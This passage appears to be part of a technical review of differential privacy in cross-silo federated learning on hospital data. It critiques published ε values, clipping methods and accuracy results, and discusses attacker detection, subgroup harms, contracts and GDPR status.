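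Audits are especially likely to miss rare failures. The program described earlier, which sends all its records if the server returns a random six-digit number, would pass any ordinary audit. *Tight Auditing* put the canary into every batch in most of its experiments, which makes errors in adding noise easier to find but does not test for errors in sampling.

The number of runs also limits what an audit can find. With 1,000 runs of each kind, an audit using the simple ratio can show only that ε is at least 5.6, even if the attacker never makes a mistake. Such an audit could not refute a claim of ε = 8, so passing it is no evidence for that claim. Anyone who reports a passed audit should therefore state the highest ε it could have detected, what the attacker saw, and which version of the software was running.

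### Catching attackers during training

Some researchers try to detect attackers instead of limiting what they can learn. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) tests a method for networks with a trusted server. In every round, the server sends each participant the same secret batch of 16 examples, and the participant must return a compact fingerprint of the gradient. A participant who has altered the shared model to extract other people's data will return the wrong fingerprint.

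Different computers round numbers differently, so the server accepts fingerprints in which up to 5% of the blocks are wrong. Honest machines using ordinary processors differed by at most 3.2%. Graphics processors could differ by as much as 87%, so the method forbids them for this step.

In a test with five participants and everyday photographs, the fingerprints detected all 48 attackers who altered the model during normal training and raised no false alarms. But they missed the attacker in all 48 cases where the attacker answered from an untouched copy and altered a second one. Participants who only analyze the models they receive don't change the fingerprint either, and the only sign of them was a slower response. One way of measuring delays never detected them. Another did, but it wrongly flagged half the honest participants when simulated network delays varied by 200 milliseconds.

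Kuehne-Schlinkert also measured how much differential privacy would reduce model performance on Texas100, a standard 100-class dataset for membership inference. The models trained on 10,000 records. An attack score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance.

| Training | Accuracy on new records | Membership attack score |
|---|---|---|
| without privacy | 53% | 0.79 |
| ε = 8 | 42% | 0.55 |
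| ε = 1 | 21% | 0.52 |

Accuracy falls severely at ε = 1, but these figures don't show that detection is the better choice. Kuehne-Schlinkert acknowledges that the private models were trained in one place while the detector ran in a federated network, and that the two methods have different purposes. Differential privacy limits what every attacker can learn, whereas the detector reacts after the attacker has read the model. The results average only two or three runs, and the attack score comes from a simple loss-based test, so a stronger attack could find more leakage at ε = 8.

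The detector relies on an honest server, so it doesn't address the threat that ISRL-DP guards against. A network could use it to discourage members from tampering with the model, but each hospital would still need to add its own noise if its patients don't trust the server.

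## Judging the results reported from hospital data

Papers on models trained with differential privacy on hospital data usually report an ε and an accuracy. To judge these two numbers, readers need details that many papers leave out. Six questions cover most of those details.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does ε cover a record, a patient or an institution? | ε = 0.5 per scan means ε = 10 for a patient with 20 scans. |
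| Who sees the data or messages before someone adds noise? | Patients have to trust that party. |
| Do ε and δ cover the whole of training? | Some papers give the ε of one round or one statistic. |
| What limits the effect of one record? | Noise can hide a change only up to a limit that the program enforces. |
| Does ε include tuning? | Choosing settings on patients' records also reveals something about them. |
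| Were the silos real hospitals? | An artificial split may make silos more alike than hospitals are, or less. |

It also helps to compare the model with a rule that makes the same prediction for every patient. If 70% of patients don't have a disease, predicting that nobody has it is right 70% of the time. Some of the private models below do worse than that.

### Lung cancer statistics from three French hospitals

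*Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues, 2025) describes the DARAH project, in which real hospitals in Toulouse, Reims and Suresnes compared the treatment of metastatic lung cancer before and after the first wave of COVID-19. They had 149 patients in all, about 50 each. Each hospital rightly added Laplace noise to its own results before sending them to a central node, so patients didn't have to trust that node. However, the project only computed statistics such as counts and averages. It didn't train a prediction model, so it can't show how much privacy protection during training would worsen a model.

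The researchers first tried values of ε closer to 1, but the noise made the results unusable. They settled on ε = 5 for most statistics and ε = 60 for each t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose disease progressed, before and after the wave | 63 and 55 | 63 and 55 |
| Average length of first treatment, before | 179.7 days | 189.5 days |
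| Average length of first treatment, after | 255.2 days | 287.4 days |
| p-value for the difference in length | 0.09 | 0.051 |
| Average length, both periods together | 217.2 days | 198.9 days |

The counts barely changed, because at ε = 5 the noise in a count is typically less than one patient. Treatment lengths changed more, because one patient's treatment can last for years. The noisy results also contradict each other. The noisy averages for the two periods imply an overall average of about 238 days, but the noisy overall average is 199. The longest treatment before the wave is 1,360 days, but the longest in the whole study is 525.

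Ryffel and colleagues report no significant difference between the periods, with or without noise. But the noise moved the p-value from 0.09 to just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and another draw of the noise could have put it below. The researchers did not run a private version of the study's final analyses, which adjust for the type of treatment, because they thought those regressions were too complex to run with a moderate privacy budget.

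The researchers give no total ε, although they note that the budgets add up. The two t-tests and the five tables of counts alone come to ε = 145, which offers no protection because it allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about $10^{63}$. The study already complied with French rules without differential privacy, so the researchers openly put usefulness first. They estimate that the more demanding calculations need about a thousand patients per hospital. With 20 times as many patients, the same amount of noise would correspond to an ε of roughly 3 per t-test instead of 60.

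### Noise or encryption for predicting heart disease

Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease*, compared these two protections on Swedish registry data about 660,427 people. The Finnish team trained models to predict who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. They divided the data by county among four computers, two on their own platform and two that software companies ran in the cloud. The people and the network were real, but none of the four sites was a hospital, and a national agency had already collected all the data in one place.

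The table gives averages over the four counties. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who later fell ill than to a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Protection | AUC | Future cases flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | none | 0.680 | 18.4% | 10.3% |
| Neural network | encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 9.9% |
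| Neural network | noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Logistic regression | none | 0.663 | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Logistic regression | encryption | 0.664 | 20.5% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | noise | 0.623 | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The noise lowered the neural network's AUC only slightly. But at the threshold used, the noisy network flagged a smaller share of future cases than of everyone else, so picking people at random would have worked about as well. A hospital that acts on alerts should compare these two shares before looking at the AUC.

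The reported budgets, ε = 1 for the neural network and ε = 10,000 for the logistic regression, don't cover the whole of training. In this method, ε controls the noise used to choose which parameters a silo sends, while a separate setting controls the noise in their values. Training also took 250 rounds. Even if ε = 1 covered everything in a round, the total ε would be 250 by simple addition, or about 208 with zero-concentrated accounting at δ = 10⁻⁶. The researchers compared several privacy settings before choosing these, and the reported ε doesn't include the privacy loss from that comparison.

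Each silo clipped its whole update instead of each person's gradient. The limit on how much the update can change is then the same whether one person's data change or the whole county's, so a meaningful ε would require enough noise to hide the whole county's data. Clipping per person should work far better here, because the smallest silo trained on about 55,000 people and the logistic regression had only 11 parameters. By the rule of thumb from the accuracy estimates, $d \le n\varepsilon^2$ with the factor for δ, the model should then lose little accuracy down to an ε of about 0.05. That rule is rough, but 0.05 is so far below 10,000 that the clipping method is more likely to be the problem than differential privacy itself.

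Sharma and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more sensitive to noise. In theory, larger models should be more sensitive, and their two models had different clipping bounds and noise settings, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. They also recommend encryption as the more practical choice. Training the neural network took 17.7 hours with encryption, 17.4 with noise and 10.5 with neither, and encryption didn't reduce accuracy. But encryption doesn't limit what the shared model reveals, and the silos decrypt that model in every round.

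### Sepsis prediction without a limit on one patient's influence

*Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used records of 648 surgical patients from three Chinese hospitals. The silos are the real hospitals, which contributed 538, 86 and 24 patients. All 24 patients at the smallest hospital had sepsis.

Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, computes the change in the parameters $\Delta\theta$, and adds Laplace noise of scale $\Delta f/\varepsilon$ to every parameter. For this to give ε-differential privacy, $\Delta f$ must be at least the most that one patient's record could change the update, adding up the changes in all the parameters. The study instead sets

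$$\Delta f = \frac{\lVert \Delta\theta\rVert_1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is the size of the update the hospital happens to have computed, divided by the square root of its number of patients. There is no clipping, so nothing enforces the limit that the noise relies on.

Suppose that with one value of Alice's record, the patients' effects cancel and the update is exactly zero. The formula then adds no noise, and the hospital sends zeros. With another value, the update and the noise are both nonzero, so anyone who reads the message can tell the two cases apart. The method therefore isn't differentially private for any ε. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the scale of the noise always depends on the records, and a model with many parameters gives an attacker many samples from which to estimate that scale.

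The noise still makes the hospitals' models less accurate. For a model with 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, the noise at the largest hospital, which has 371 training patients, would be about 50 times the average change in a parameter. The paper reports neither the number of rounds nor a total ε.

| Setting | AUC | Accuracy | Sepsis patients flagged | Other patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0.89 | 82% | 56% | 7% |
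| "ε = 10" | 0.79 | 69% | 77% | 34% |
| "ε = 5" | 0.68 | 67% | 70% | 34% |
| "ε = 1" | 0.64 | 61% | 63% | 41% |

Of the 195 test patients, 138 didn't have sepsis, so predicting that nobody has it would be right 71% of the time. All three noisy models are less accurate than that. They do find more of the sepsis patients than the model without noise, but only because they flag many more patients overall.

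Tian and colleagues simulated an attack on the server and concluded that attackers can't recover patients' data. But the errors they report measure how far predicted probabilities of sepsis were from the true diagnoses, not how closely anyone could reconstruct a patient's record.

### When the guarantee covers a whole institution

*Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) proposes a framework for banks and hospitals that is intended to resist both sabotage and attempts to learn private data. Each institution clips its whole update to length $C$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.2C$, and sends the result to the server. For every parameter, the server discards the highest and lowest 30% of the values and averages the rest, so that a few malicious institutions can't steer the model.

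The test used 12,000 synthetic records and 20 simulated institutions, five of which sabotaged the training by reversing and doubling their updates. Ordinary training without sabotage gave an F1 score of 0.72. (F1 is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms.) With sabotage, discarding extreme values gave a score of 0.39, and adding noise as well lowered it to 0.12. The noise spreads out the honest updates, which makes the malicious ones harder to recognize. Accuracy with both protections was 65%, lower than the roughly 70% a model would get by always predicting the more common class.

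Nayak gives a formula for ε but calls it useful only for interpretation and recommends a proper privacy accountant for real systems. For the main experiment, the formula gives an ε of about 9.3. The formula assumes each institution has a one-in-twenty chance of taking part in each round, but in the algorithm all 20 institutions take part in all 60 rounds. Against a server that reads every message, zero-concentrated accounting gives an ε of about 940 for adding or removing an institution's contribution and about 3,400 for replacing it.

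Patients at these hospitals get no stronger a guarantee than the hospitals themselves. Each hospital adds the noise before it sends anything, so the guarantee for the whole hospital also covers each patient, but ε = 3,400 is too large to protect either. The same noise would have protected patients well if the hospital had clipped each patient's gradient to $C$ and sent one noisy average per round. An institution of average size has 480 training records, so one patient could change the message by at most $2C/480$. Over 60 rounds, that gives ε ≈ 0.8 for replacing a patient's record. Nayak acknowledges that the framework doesn't rule out every inference about single records and suggests adding record-level noise during local training where the records are especially sensitive.

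### Accuracy loss across medical studies

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. These are some of the results they collected:

| Data | Measure | Without privacy | Larger ε | Smaller ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | AUC | 99.7% | 99.3% (ε = 8) | 92% (ε = 0.5) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 87.4% (ε = 7.9) | 84.0% (ε = 0.5) |
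| MRI scans | accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Speech recordings | accuracy | 99.1% | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) |
| Tabular data | AUC | 98% | 92% (ε = 10) | 70% (ε = 1) |
| Skin images | accuracy | 69.1% | 61.2% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

For scans and X-rays, the loss in accuracy is small at an ε around 8 and noticeable at 1 or below. Models lose more accuracy on other kinds of data, which the review attributes largely to smaller datasets and more varied inputs. Pretraining makes a big difference. In one of the chest X-ray studies, private models trained from scratch learned nothing useful, while pretrained ones kept most of their accuracy.

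The review describes ε between 5 and 10 as strong protection, which is hard to accept because at ε = 8 the guarantee allows a 1% suspicion about a patient to grow to 97%. The good results in the fourth column therefore come with a weak privacy guarantee.

The figures are also an imperfect guide for hospital networks. Of the 29 studies that the review lists as using noisy gradient descent, 20 trained on pooled data, where hospitals don't each have to add the full noise. Reporting is worse in the nine federated studies, five of which omit the accounting method, compared with three of the 20 pooled ones. Many papers also omit δ, the clipping bound, or the number of passes through the data. One federated study of tissue images reports 81% accuracy at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10, so chance or other settings must have mattered more than the noise. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that every study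 report results with and without privacy, at several values of ε, along with δ and the accounting method.

### Patients who lose more than others

An average result can hide a large drop in performance for a small group of patients. Clipping shortens the long gradients of patients whom the model predicts badly, and noise obscures the contributions of small groups first. In the worked example of a hospital with 10,000 patients, the noise in one message had a length of 0.11, while a group that makes up 5% of those patients can contribute at most 0.05 to the average gradient. Averaging over repeated rounds and other hospitals' messages removes some of the noise, but the model still learns about this group much more slowly than about the majority.

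There is little evidence from medicine on whether differential privacy affects some groups more than others. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that checked, and only three of those tested several values of ε. In the speech recordings, the noise added for privacy hurt results more for some age groups than for others. The effect varied with the type of data and the task, and almost nobody looked at combined groups, such as older women. The review found hardly any attempts to correct these differences during training.

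A hospital should compare the rate of missed diagnoses in each patient group with and without the noise added for privacy. Comparing how often the model predicts disease in each group can mislead, because some diseases are more common in some groups.

Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, suggest an automatic audit that calculates performance for every site and subgroup and stops the training if the gaps exceed a limit agreed beforehand. They also want each site to document its privacy budget and expected loss of accuracy, so that sites with few resources don't bear most of the burden.

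The audit also reveals some information about patients, because its results come from their records. In the earlier example, ten accuracy reports on 2,000 validation patients needed noise of 0.85 percentage points each. For a subgroup of 50 patients, the same privacy budget would require noise of 34 points, making the reports useless. Hospitals can check small groups in-house or combine them across sites with secure aggregation, but stopping training because of such a check also reveals some information about the patients.

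### Why so few hospital networks use the guarantee

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) argue in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* that the main obstacles are organizational. They interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organizations, mostly in healthcare and finance, and compared the interviewees' concerns with the topics of the 200 most cited papers on the subject. The papers concentrate on problems such as faster communication and differences between organizations' data, while the interviewees talked more about persuading organizations to take part, agreeing on data formats and getting approval from several legal departments.

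All 21 interviewees said that their projects run under legal contracts between organizations that already have a relationship. Every deployed system had one trusted coordinator. Some interviewees were working on differential privacy or encryption, but others said their use didn't require these. Only four interviewees came from organizations that own the data, while ten worked for companies or groups that supply the platforms, so the interviews reflect suppliers' views more than hospitals'.

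Small datasets are probably another reason. One interviewee spoke of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution. By the rule of thumb, a model trained on 200 records with ε = 1 can have at most about 15 parameters before privacy becomes the main source of error. A hospital network with so few records can't train a useful image model from scratch under ISRL-DP, even with legal agreements in place.

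Governance guidance also tends to reserve differential privacy for exceptional cases. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (McWeeney, 2026) offers academic medical centers a matrix that rates the data and the model separately as high or low risk. Encryption, differential privacy or both are mandatory only when the data and the model are each rated high risk, as with a large language model trained on health records for use in clinical decisions. For identifiable patient data and a simple model, such as a linear one, the matrix lists trusted administrators and checks on memorization and resistance to attack, but not added noise.

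That rule is wrong for simple models. A patient's measurements can be recovered from the gradient of a logistic regression by simple division, and added noise harms this kind of model least. The rating makes more sense for the risk that a finished model memorizes patients, which is a greater concern with large models. McWeeney presents the matrix as an illustration to guide discussion, not as a validated tool. Two coauthors work for NVIDIA, whose software is the example throughout.

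The same guidance suggests choosing ε in a pilot study on less sensitive data, by taking the lowest value at which the model still works. That value may still be too high to protect patients, so a hospital network also has to work out what value would be safe, given the harm it wants to prevent.

### Relying on contracts and secure aggregation

Many hospital networks could reasonably question whether they need the noise. Gorkhali and Shrestha consider secure aggregation the most practical starting point for hospitals, with differential privacy added when someone requires a formal guarantee. The members of a hospital network are few and know each other, and a contract can forbid and penalize attempts to identify patients. Secure aggregation also preserves accuracy, which matters for patient safety. In the Swedish registry data, the share of future heart patients that the neural network flagged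 fell by more than half when the researchers added noise.

But a contract works only if someone notices the breach. A member that analyzes a model it has lawfully received leaves no trace in the network, and a thief or later buyer of the model did not sign the contract. Kuo and colleagues similarly point out that contracts let the parties retaliate but add no defense against attacks. Secure aggregation doesn't solve this problem, because the sum and the finished model can still reveal records. McWeeney makes the same point about the finished model under homomorphic encryption.

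Each side of this argument is right for some networks. Three hospitals with 100 patients each, which trust one another and keep the model in-house, may be right to rely on contracts and secure aggregation instead of differential privacy, as long as they don't tell patients that the model can't reveal anything about them. A network with 10,000 patients per hospital and a small model has no good reason to leave out differential privacy, because the noise would barely reduce the model's accuracy. If a network plans to publish or sell its model, contracts between the members can't protect patients from whoever obtains it.

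Contracts are necessary in any case. Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written agreement that settles who is legally responsible, who may use the model, how members report incidents, and what happens when a patient withdraws consent or a hospital leaves. They also advise explaining federated learning in plain language on consent forms. A network that uses differential privacy could state ε, δ and the unit they cover in the same agreement, and explain them to patients in plain language too.

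### Whether updates and models are personal data

European data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people, so the legal position depends partly on whether an update or a model counts as personal data. In the Swedish heart failure project, the regulator IMY treated exchanging model contributions as disclosing personal data.

Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, reports that legal reviewers hold a similar view. Local models and updates will often remain personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while the status of the combined model is much less certain. Under the regulation, whether data are personal depends on which means of identifying someone are reasonably likely to be used. The EU's Court of Justice has clarified that data stripped of names may be personal data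 for one party and not for another, depending on who has the additional information needed to identify people.

By that reasoning, an update could be personal data for the hospital that sent it but not for a server that can't link it to anyone. A small ε would support this argument, because it limits what the server could learn by any means, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Ryffel and colleagues state that differential privacy alone doesn't make data anonymous under current rules, and Jacquemin doesn't give an ε that would be low enough.

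Even when the data stays local, the hospitals, the research consortium and whoever runs the server may all be joint controllers, meaning they share legal responsibility because they decide together why and how to use the data. Jacquemin therefore advises caution and expects most networks to need a lawful basis, a clear division of duties and a data protection impact assessment, even when they train by federated learning. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* is more optimistic that federated learning can reduce regulatory risk, but only if its designers build in security from the start. The impact assessment is a good place for a network to answer the six questions about its own system before it trains on any patient's records.
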